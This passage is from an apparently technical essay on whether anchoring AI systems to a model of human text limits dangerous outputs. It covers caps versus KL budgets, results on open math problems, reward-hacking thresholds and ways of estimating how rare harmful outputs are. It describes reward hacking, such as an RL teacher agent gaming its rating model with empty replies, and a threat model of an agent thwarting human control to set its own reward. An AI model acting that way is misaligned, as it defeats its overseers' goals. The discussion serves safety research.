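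Fitting a curve of this form to Brown and colleagues' two figures gives a b of about 0.2. After 250 samples, the remaining issues would have an average u of about one in 1,250. After a million samples, the model would have fixed about 90% of the issues, and the rest would have an average u of about one in five million. This is a long extrapolation, and two points cannot test the shape of a curve. If some issues have a u of practically zero, progress would stop sooner.

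On this curve, each tenfold increase in samples solves about 37% of the remaining problems and raises the limit on dangerous outputs by a factor of ten. Difficult tasks therefore have no single value of u, and no single cap makes them all solvable. People had already solved the problems in these benchmarks, but if the tail continues among problems that nobody has solved, some would be solvable with a cap of a hundred and others would need a cap above a billion.

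### What reinforcement learning adds

The models that now solve open problems have had substantial training beyond imitating human text, much of it reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Their success therefore does not directly show what u is under a human prior, because reinforcement learning may have raised the probability of solutions the original model could already find, or it may have given the model new abilities.

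*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that developers trained further using verifiable rewards. The comparison covers several model families and training algorithms, on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The further-trained models did better when each model had one try or a few, but the base models overtook them when each had many tries.

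An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. Training then concentrates probability on one kind of solution at the expense of another, which raises the chance on one problem to 90% and lowers it on the other to 0.1%. With one try per problem, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 5%. With 100 tries, the base model has a more than 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model averages only about 55%.

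The same paper examined how probable the trained models' reasoning was under the base models. It concluded that the base models could already sample this reasoning, and that the base model therefore limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from the outputs of a stronger teacher, did introduce new patterns of reasoning. Because a language model gives some probability to every string, the claim that the base models could sample this reasoning is trivial unless sampling finds solutions in practice. The pass@k results show that it does, but they do not show what would happen on a problem that neither model solved.

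*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite position, that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of the base model. A curriculum orders the training problems, typically from easier to harder. The usual argument for using one is that when only one sample in a billion solves a problem, there is almost never a success to reward. Training on easier problems that share some steps with the hard one may raise its success rate until a few samples succeed, and ordinary training can then continue. Both papers may be right, since one reports what reinforcement learning did in the models it tested and the other concerns what a particular order of training can do.

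The dispute matters for anchoring because each side implies a different value of u. Suppose a trained model solves some problem 60% of the time. If training only made existing solutions more likely, the base model might have solved it 1% of the time. Best-of-100 sampling from the base model, which stays within a cap of 100, would then do about as well as the trained model. These useful outputs would not be rare enough to cause problems for a developer who anchors, but the base model would also limit what anyone could achieve.

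If training added the ability, the base model's chance of producing a solution might have been one in a billion, and training would have made solutions 600 million times as likely. A developer could not expect much protection from a cap that allowed that much amplification. The achievements of heavily trained models would then be evidence for the objection, because an anchor to the base model would have prevented them.

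The pass@k results support the view that training mainly amplifies what the model can already do, at least on benchmark problems whose solutions are common enough for sampling to find. The question remains open for the hardest problems, which matter most for the objection.

### A measurement on open problems

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, has tested models on unsolved mathematical problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website cataloguing the many hundreds of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, where a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

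Adamczewski and Bloom gave each of five models one attempt at each of 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but that solution did not count because it cost $405.

Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cautions that these further attempts do not count as a benchmark score. Across all attempts, Astra solved five conjectures at least once.

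| Problem | Subject | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sets of whole numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Infinite graphs that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Prime factors of the sums of pairs of numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Trees contained in graphs with many edges | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
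| 571 | How many edges a graph can have while avoiding a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, and Adamczewski and Bloom think it is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems. Astra disproved it in half of its attempts, so a solution that had been missing from the human record for 95 years was not rare for this system. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. The probability of solving a problem is the sum of the probabilities of all its solutions, which can differ in argument as well as wording.

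Most of the set was much harder. Astra completed 172 attempts at 56 of the other 63 conjectures and solved none. If its average chance of success had been 2% per attempt, the probability of failing all 172 would have been only about 3%, so its average chance was probably lower. The evidence on any single conjecture is much weaker, because few had more than a handful of attempts. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving a conjecture on each attempt, as it seems to have had for problems 548 and 571, it would still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time.

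The costs show the same diminishing returns as the sampling curves. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 and solved two conjectures, while all attempts together cost over $220,000 and solved five. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a solution at about $10,000 under the benchmark's rules.

These success rates are not values of u for a human prior. Each attempt involves far more selection than a single draw, because the model can spend many hours running code, delegating work to subagents and testing parts of a proof in Lean. OpenAI also trained Astra heavily with reinforcement learning, so it is not a plain model of human text. A model trained only on human data might be a little less likely than Astra to disprove problem 1, or a billion times less likely, depending on what reinforcement learning adds.

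Requiring a Lean proof has the opposite effect, since a model may find a correct argument and fail to formalise it. Epoch AI reports that the proof for an earlier OpenAI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, largely because the Lean library lacked a result the proof needed. Solutions in prose may therefore be considerably more probable than solutions in Lean.

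### Results since the first Erdős test

By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 conjectures had solutions, some possibly found without AI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release that month. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the manuscripts fall into 372 families of related results. Counting each family as one solved problem gives a success rate of about 9%, but this is a rough estimate because some manuscripts report partial progress. Most results followed one fixed procedure and took about three hours of computation on average.

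Outsiders cannot yet check how rare these solutions were. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that OpenAI did not publish its prompts or the computing time for each problem. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that people should treat claims about single agents solving problems in one go as unverified until others can replicate them with the model. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but not how many attempts failed.

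The same difficulty affects results that appear to cost less. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that an internal version of Astra found ten new results using about $2,000 of tokens, or $200 each. If that figure leaves out failed attempts, on these problems or on others, it understates how rare the solutions were. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that in January 2026, a database that did track attempts at Erdős problems showed success rates of 1–2%, mostly on easier problems. The problems Bloom chose were harder, yet Astra solved 3% of them under a fixed budget a few months later. The probability of a solution depends on the model and the budget, and it can change a great deal within a year.

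The most striking result is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it by working with the company's Claude models. The hypothesis concerns a function closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that the Lean proof runs to 17 million lines and that independent mathematicians verified it with several proof checkers. Even at one nat per line, the probability of that exact text would be e^(−17 million).

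People had greatly underestimated the chance of such a result. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might arrive in 2050. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of the year. djbinder (2026) called frontier AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on 2 December.

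The Riemann proof gives no estimate of u, because it is one success by a mathematician and a model together, and the announcement gives no indication of how often the same collaboration would have failed. The proof may not be beyond human ability either. Mathematicians are still checking a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI and had shown to colleagues months earlier.

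Measuring u directly under a human prior would require sampling from a base model, which is expensive when u is very small. To show with reasonable confidence that solutions to one problem have a probability below one in a billion, a developer would need about three billion samples without a success, which would cost $30 million at one cent each.

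## How easily do dangerous outputs get through at the same strength of selection?

The lower the prior probability of useful outputs, u, the further a system must depart from the prior to produce them reliably. The resulting risk of dangerous outputs depends on the anchor, the score and d, the prior probability of dangerous outputs. An amplification cap just loose enough to allow reliable useful outputs limits the probability of dangerous ones to d/u, whatever the score. A KL budget large enough to allow the same useful outputs sets a far weaker limit.

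### A KL budget compared with a cap

Suppose useful outputs have a prior probability of one in a million, and a developer wants the system to produce one every time. Each useful output must then become a million times as likely as before. The KL divergence is the average log-ratio, so it is log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. A developer who caps the ratio instead must set the cap at one million.

Now suppose dangerous outputs have a prior probability of one in a billion, and a flawed score ranks them first. The cap holds their total probability to one in a thousand. Under a KL budget, the cheapest way to raise a group of outputs from a prior probability d to a new probability a is to scale up the whole group by one factor and scale down everything else by another. This costs

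a × log(a/d) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − d)).

With d at one in a billion and a = 0.696, the first term is 0.696 × log(696,000,000), or 14.17 nats. The second is 0.304 × log(0.304), or −0.36 nats. The total is 13.81 nats, so the budget allows a dangerous output about 70% of the time.

| Prior probability of dangerous outputs | Highest probability under a cap of one million | Highest probability under a budget of 13.8 nats |
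|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 100% | 100% |
| One in a billion | 0.1% | 69.6% |
| One in a trillion | 0.0001% | 52.5% |

Each row makes the dangerous outputs a thousand times rarer, which lowers the cap's limit by a factor of a thousand. The budget's limit falls much more slowly, because the number of nats needed to reach an output grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. Making a one-in-a-billion output certain takes 20.7 nats, only 1.5 times as many as a one-in-a-million output.

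The figures in the table are worst cases. A system gets close to them only if the score favours the dangerous outputs strongly enough and the prior gives those outputs appreciable probability. People might never do the dangerous thing, so a developer could hope that d is practically zero.

### Why an imitator gives probability to things people never do

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue against this hope in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*. A developer cannot measure a system's departure from people, only its departure from a model that imitates them. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1%. The divergence of people from the imitator is only log(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, so the imitator looks nearly perfect by the measure used to train it. A system that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite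 divergence from people, because it sometimes does what they never do.

Their main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable model of the demonstrators' behaviour. Each model starts with a prior weight that halves with every extra bit in its program, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes more behaviour. This method, called Solomonoff induction, is impossible to run but serves as a standard of careful prediction from limited data.

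The theorem applies whenever something unprecedented happens, meaning an event E that has never occurred in the history so far. For any score and any target value below the best achievable, there is a policy that beats the target and whose divergence from the imitator, over the whole remaining lifetime, is at most

Δ = K(score) + K(E) + K(target) + C bits.

K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, and C is a constant. The target is a number that the program needs in order to recognise a good enough policy. One bit is about 0.69 nats.

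The proof constructs the policy inside the imitator:

1. Take any model of the demonstrators. Build a second model that behaves identically until E occurs and afterwards follows a policy that scores above the target.
2. The second model's program needs at most Δ extra bits, so its prior weight is at least 1/2^Δ times that of the first.
3. Before E occurs, the two models make identical predictions. No amount of earlier data can favour one over the other, and the ratio of their weights stays the same.
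4. When E occurs, at least about 1/2^Δ of the imitator's total weight therefore predicts that the demonstrators will start following the high-scoring policy.
5. A system that switches to this policy pays at most Δ bits once, and nothing more for continuing.

The theorem gives a lower bound on d, as defined above. If the high-scoring policy is harmful, its prior probability under the ideal imitator is at least about 1/2^Δ, even if no demonstrator would follow it. Cohen and colleagues describe a setting in which it would be harmful, where a capable agent in the real world could secure maximal reward by thwarting human control and setting its own reward, and no safe strategy does nearly as well. The theorem does not show that real settings are like this.

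The floor could be extremely low. Cohen and colleagues consider C small, since it covers only the code for a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditions. But even short programs can take hundreds of bits. If Δ were 300, the floor would be about one in 10⁹⁰, and the policy would need about 208 nats, far more than the 13.8 in the example above. However, it would need them only once, and a system allowed 0.01 nats per token would accumulate that many in about 21,000 tokens. Agents can produce far more than that in a single task.

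More training data hardly helps. It affects the limit only because, once simple events have occurred, the events that remain unprecedented are more complex, which raises K(E). Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous data sets.

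The theorem holds for every score, including scores that reward good outputs. A program that searches for a Lean proof of a given conjecture can be short, so the same argument gives a lower bound on u for some superhuman results. But Solomonoff induction ignores computing time, and a practical model may give negligible probability to the result of a search that would take centuries.

### The silent teacher

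Cohen and colleagues also tested part of the argument on the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent that played a teacher in a written conversation, while the base model wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a separate model rated how positive the student's words were, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

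The base model was also the anchor. The researchers built the agent so that its total divergence from the base model over an episode could not exceed a budget of 10 or 20 nats. Best-of-60,000 sampling can produce a divergence of at most about 10 nats. A one-in-a-million output requires 13.8 nats, which falls between the two budgets.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty replies. An empty reply from the teacher led to an empty reply from the student, which the rating model scored as neutral, worth 0.5. Short exchanges let the agent fit in more of these rewards, and it switched from double to single spacing for the same reason. It used most of its budget in the first few replies. After that, the base model itself treated silence as the likely continuation, so staying silent used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent produced this pattern less reliably, but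 it used nearly all its budget trying and had moderate success.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It usually preferred the teacher with the smaller departure.

| Comparison | Judged "better" | Judged "more complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model against 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model against 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
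| 10-nat agent against 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make certain a kind of conversation that would otherwise occur about once in 22,000 (e¹⁰). Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations collected for training would have a teacher repeatedly answering a student's remarks with silence. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from human behaviour while staying within 10 nats of the model of it. Their claim about silent teachers is a judgement, and they did not check it by counting such cases in any data.

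In longer episodes, the agent had more time to benefit from its initial switch. The total budget was unchanged, so the budget per token fell. Yet the 10-nat agent gave empty replies about as often as in shorter episodes, and the 20-nat agent gave them more often. A small divergence per token is therefore weak evidence that a long interaction will stay normal.

The experiment supports only part of the theorem. Silence is a simple behaviour, but not because it is optimal for the score, so the experiment does not test the step that links high reward to short programs. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that the base model and the training were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely. They trained only three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller, and discarded one of the four because it learned to get much less reward than the others. The worst outcome was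 also only a condescending teacher.

They propose a more cautious imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. But they concede the objection to anchoring, that any KL penalty strict enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

### Scores with heavy-tailed errors

The silent teacher exploited a score that rated an empty reply as half as good as the best possible one. How much an exploit can gain for each nat depends on how large the score's errors can be. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the score as U = V + X, where V is an output's true value and X is the error. It then studies the case where X is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

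When the score is heavy-tailed, a system can provably reach any average score, however high, at any KL divergence above zero. The method is to pick a threshold t and raise the total probability of outputs scoring above t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average.

Suppose the prior probability of scoring above t is 1/t³. Outputs scoring above 1,000 then have a prior probability of one in a billion. Raising this to 1% adds at least 10 to the average score and requires a KL divergence from the prior of about 0.15 nats. Outputs scoring above a million have a prior probability of one in 10¹⁸. Raising this to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10 to the average score, but this more extreme exploit requires a divergence of only about 0.0003 nats.

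With a light tail, a higher threshold doesn't reduce the KL divergence needed to raise the average. If the probability of scoring above t is e^(−t), adding 10 to the average takes about 10 nats whether the threshold is 1,000 or a million. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with a light tail, a limited KL divergence allows only a limited rise in the average.

Together, the two results produce an effect called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If true value is light-tailed and the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the base model, without providing more true value than that model does. "Catastrophic" here means that optimisation adds no true value. It would also cause harm only if the outputs with extreme errors were dangerous.

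A quantilizer does little better on usefulness. Kwa and colleagues also analyse sampling from the prior's outputs that score above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, the average true value of the selected outputs returns to the prior's average as the threshold rises, because extreme scores come almost entirely from extreme errors. The cap still limits hidden harm, but stronger selection stops finding better outputs, so the developer takes on risk without getting the discoveries.

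The paper also shows that weakening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit. This result depends on independence. In one of the paper's counterexamples, true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The score is exact except for mediocre outputs, those with values between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true value, but the highest scores still go to mediocre outputs with lucky errors. As selection grows stronger, the average true value approaches 1 instead of rising without limit. The paper says it approaches 0, but mediocre outputs with values near 1 need the smallest errors to pass a high threshold, so they come to dominate.

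To see which case real systems resemble, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are models trained on human preferences to score text. One was based on Pythia 1.4B and the other was Starling 7B-alpha. Scores on ordinary text from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, as did the Pythia-based model's scores on random strings of tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random strings were normally distributed.

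In a direct search for strings that Starling would overrate, the best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would use 13.35 nats of KL divergence, nearly all that the earlier example allowed, and would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

This is good news, but it only covers two small reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested in 2024. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, so it could have missed a worse exploit. Light-tailed scores are evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof. Kwa and colleagues also think the errors probably depend on true value in practice.

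A developer can rule out the heavy-tailed case by using a bounded score, such as one that only records whether a test passed. With a fixed KL penalty, a bounded score caps how much more likely any output can become, but with a KL budget it does not give this protection. If only dangerous outputs score 1 and all others score 0, a budget of 13.8 nats is enough to raise the chance of a dangerous output from one in a billion to about 70%. Developers often adjust the penalty during training to hold the divergence near a target, which makes it act much like a budget.

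### The hacking threshold for best-of-n

With best-of-n, a cap limits the damage to n × d, but if the score is imperfect, more draws can make the results worse long before this limit matters. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines the *hacking threshold* as the strength of selection beyond which average true value falls while the proxy score keeps rising.

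To calculate it, rank the prior's outputs by proxy score and let r(s) be the average true value of outputs at rank s, where s runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The winner of best-of-n has rank s with density n × sⁿ⁻¹, so the average true value is

f(n) = ∫ r(s) × n × sⁿ⁻¹ ds, from s = 0 to 1.

The threshold is where the derivative with respect to n is zero:

∫ r(s) × (1 + n log s) × sⁿ⁻¹ ds = 0.

The factor 1 + n log s is positive roughly when s lies in the top 1/n, so adding another draw moves probability into this top slice from everything below it. The developer should stop adding draws when the top slice is no longer better than what it replaces.

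*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example of this pattern. Five outputs have prior probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and true values of 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1 respectively. The score ranks rarer outputs higher, so it overrates the two rarest.

| Number of draws | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 |

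The hacking threshold is eight draws. At 100 draws, the system does worse than it would without selection. With a second score, which overrates the most common output, even best-of-2 lowers the average to 0.18.

Khalaf and colleagues call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, but they prove only that, under their theorem's conditions, average true value can change direction at most once as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. For example, a score that is wrong by a constant still ranks everything correctly, so selecting by it never causes a decline.

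In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the score's ranking of only the highest-scoring responses. As n increased, the true value achieved by best-of-n rose and then fell. With the top 5% reversed, a softer rule that picks randomly among the n draws but favours higher scores achieved about 10% more true value than best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards.

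They also trained small reward models on preferences generated by a larger reward model, the stand-in for the truth, and in some runs flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Some of these runs had a hacking threshold. In others, stronger selection by the small model always lowered the true reward, so the best choice was not to select.

For rare outputs, the threshold can come very early. Suppose an output's true value equals its rank s, except that the top-scoring one in a million are worthless exploits. The average true value of the selected output is then highest at about 1,000 draws. At a million draws, about the number needed to find a one-in-a-million output, it falls to 0.37, below the 0.5 from a single draw. If each exploit did 10,000 times as much harm as the best ordinary output does good, the best number of draws would be about nine. A developer might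 still gain from more draws if the rarest good outputs were worth vastly more than the rest, as they would be in the cases that motivate the objection.

Finding the threshold requires samples with known true values. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating once against a better but more expensive judge, which works for faults common enough to appear in the sample. They had 12,600 responses to each prompt, and an exploit that occurs once in a million responses would be missing from about 99% of samples that size.

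Knowing the KL divergence is not enough to find the threshold either. In an example from Wahi, three outputs are equally likely under the prior, and the score overrates one of them by 1. A policy 0.28 nats from the prior makes the overrated output less likely, so the score overestimates the policy's performance by only 0.15. Another policy is just 0.013 nats from the prior but makes that output more likely, and the score overestimates its performance by 0.4.

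### Measuring how rare harmful outputs are

If a developer could measure d, the cap would give a definite limit on danger. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by putting 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse such requests, without trying to get around that training. They compared each model's most likely response with 10,000 random samples per request, and a separate model judged which responses were harmful.

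| Model | Requests with a harmful single response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Best-of-10,000 would choose from the same samples, so if its score happened to rank harmful responses first, it would return one for 74% of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B. These models are small and the requests asked for harm, so the figures are weak evidence about d for a task such as drug design. But they show that a model can look safe when sampled once and still have a d well within reach of moderate selection.

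A developer needs about 1/d samples to see a single harmful output, so small values of d take a lot of computation to measure. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make a harmful version of it, sample from that version, and reweight each harmful response by how much less likely it was under the original. If the altered model gives a harmful response half the time, and each of these is 5,000 times more likely than under the original, the estimate of d is 0.5/5,000, or one in ten thousand. They could estimate probabilities of this size with 500 samples. Their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, but that many samples can't check estimates for much rarer outputs.

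The estimates also varied greatly with the wording of the request. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of 25 paraphrases, about 200,000 times as high. None of the paraphrases was designed to defeat the safety training. A developer who uses the value of d for one prompt to set a cap may therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude for another prompt with the same meaning.

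Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, address this variation by forecasting how the worst prompt gets worse as the number of prompts grows. For each test prompt they measure the probability that the model produces a given harmful behaviour. If p(n) is the highest such probability to expect among n prompts, statistical theory suggests that, for large n,

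−log(−log p(n)) ≈ A + B × log n,

where A and B are constants. They fit this line to the ten highest values in a small test set and extend it. Suppose the worst prompt among 100 has a probability of e⁻²⁰, and the worst among 1,000 has e⁻¹⁵. Each tenfold increase then multiplies the exponent by 0.75, so the forecast for 100,000 prompts is about e⁻⁸·⁴, or one in 4,600.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To make checking practical, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The forecast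 was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Forecasts were also fairly accurate for multiple-choice questions about power-seeking and self-preservation.

None of these forecasts covered more than three orders of magnitude, and the test prompts always came from the same distribution as the later prompts. Estimating the ratio d/u requires more than this. If u is one in a million and d is estimated at one in a billion, underestimating d by a factor of 50 would mean the limit on danger is 5% rather than 0.1%.

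Several 2026 papers estimate the probabilities of rarer events. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones, so a one-in-a-billion event could become nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort to unfinished responses that seem to be heading towards the rare event.

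Both approaches need a signal that an output is getting closer to the harmful event. The ideal signal is the probability that an unfinished response will end in that event, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this probability is the number the developer wants to know. An approximate signal can still help, but someone must first define the event.

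The estimates of d are therefore most reliable for harms that a developer can already define and detect. No sampling method can estimate the frequency of harms that nobody has thought to test for. Even for known harms, Angell and colleagues warn that their judge models make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful outputs that a judge fails to recognise.

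## Can a strong verifier make it safe to select rare outputs?

Nobody can estimate the frequency of a harm that nobody has thought of, but a developer may still be able to check each output before anyone uses it. This is the main response to the objection against anchoring. Anchoring assesses an output by its probability, whereas a *verifier*, such as a proof checker or a test suite, checks the output itself. In principle, a verifier can therefore accept useful rare outputs and reject dangerous ones.

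The objection depends on developers being unable to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones in advance. This matters less for some tasks, because people can recognise a good output more easily than they can describe one beforehand. How well a verifier protects against harmful outputs then depends on how often it makes mistakes and how rare useful outputs are.

### How accurate the verifier must be

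Suppose a system draws outputs from the prior and a verifier checks each one. Let f be the *false-accept rate*, here the share of dangerous outputs that the verifier passes, and let a be the share of useful outputs that it passes. An output that is both useful and harmful counts as dangerous. Each draw produces an accepted dangerous output with probability d × f and an accepted useful one with probability u × a. Among accepted outputs, therefore,

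odds of dangerous to useful = (d × f) / (u × a).

If the verifier passes every output, f and a are both 1 and the odds are d/u, the same ratio that determines how much protection an amplification cap can give.

Take a case where a cap is no help at all. Useful outputs have a prior probability of one in a million and dangerous ones have a prior probability of one in ten thousand, so the dangerous ones are a hundred times more common. The developer will tolerate one accepted dangerous output for every thousand useful ones. If the verifier passes every useful output, the false-accept rate can be at most

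f = 0.001 × 0.000001 / 0.0001 = 0.00001,

or one in a hundred thousand. The system needs about a million draws for each useful output. Those draws contain about 100 dangerous outputs, and the verifier lets through 0.001 of them on average. A fussier verifier that rejects half of the useful outputs doubles the number of draws, and its false-accept rate must then be below one in 200,000.

The table keeps u at one in a million and the tolerated odds at one in a thousand.

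| Dangerous outputs (d) | Odds of dangerous to useful without a verifier | Highest tolerable false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|
| One in ten thousand | 100 to 1 | One in 100,000 |
| One in a million | 1 to 1 | One in 1,000 |
| One in a billion | 1 to 1,000 | 100% |
| One in a trillion | 1 to 1,000,000 | 100% |

When d is one in a billion or less, the developer could let every dangerous output through and still meet the target. The verifier is necessary anyway, because almost all the other draws are useless. If g is the share of useless outputs that it passes, then

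useless outputs accepted per useful one ≈ g / (u × a).

A verifier that passes 1% of useless outputs would leave the developer with 10,000 useless outputs for each useful one. For at least half of the accepted outputs to be useful, the verifier must pass at most one in a million useless outputs.

Mathematical proofs are usually a case of this kind, since a wrong proof seldom hurts anyone. In the first round of First Proof, AI systems including GPT-5.2 Pro confidently produced proofs for all ten unpublished problems. Only two held up under expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, and the systems' confidence didn't help identify them. OpenAI made its own attempts and, after consulting experts, said that at least six of its solutions were probably correct. Mathematicians soon found potential holes in at least one of the six.

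### Why the number of draws still matters

With best-of-n, each extra draw loosens the cap. A verifier with fixed error rates gives the same odds after ten draws as after ten million, because the formula for the odds does not include the number of draws. If those rates stay fixed, a developer with a good verifier might be able to sample for as long as the budget allows.

This fails if the developer has overestimated u. If the problem has no solution, u is zero, only mistakes can pass the verifier, and a system that resamples until something passes will eventually return a mistake. In the example above, a dangerous output passes the verifier about once in a billion draws (one in ten thousand times one in a hundred thousand). If u were one in a million, 4.6 million draws would give a 99% chance of success. If the developer stops there, the chance that a dangerous output has passed is at most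 about 0.5%, whatever the true value of u. A limit on draws is therefore still useful, though it can be much higher with a verifier.

The developer also has to know the verifier's false-accept rate. To show with 95% confidence that it is below one in 100,000, someone would have to test the verifier on about 300,000 dangerous outputs and see it reject them all. If dangerous outputs turn up once in ten thousand draws, collecting that many takes three billion draws.

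Combining verifiers may be easier, but it helps less if they tend to miss the same outputs. A verifier that misses one dangerous output in 1,000 and another that misses one in 100 would together miss one in 100,000 if their mistakes were independent. There is some evidence that AI reviewers' mistakes are not independent. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory. Twelve rounds of checking with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft. OSVerify, an AI tool for refereeing papers, then found one using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. If each round had had an independent 50% chance of finding the error, the chance of all twelve missing it would have been 1 in 4,096. Either the error was much harder to spot than that, or the reviewers shared a blind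 spot.

The same tool found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that had passed the company's internal review. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision. The review therefore made eleven false accepts if it was supposed to catch any nontrivial mistake, but perhaps none if it was only supposed to catch false theorems.

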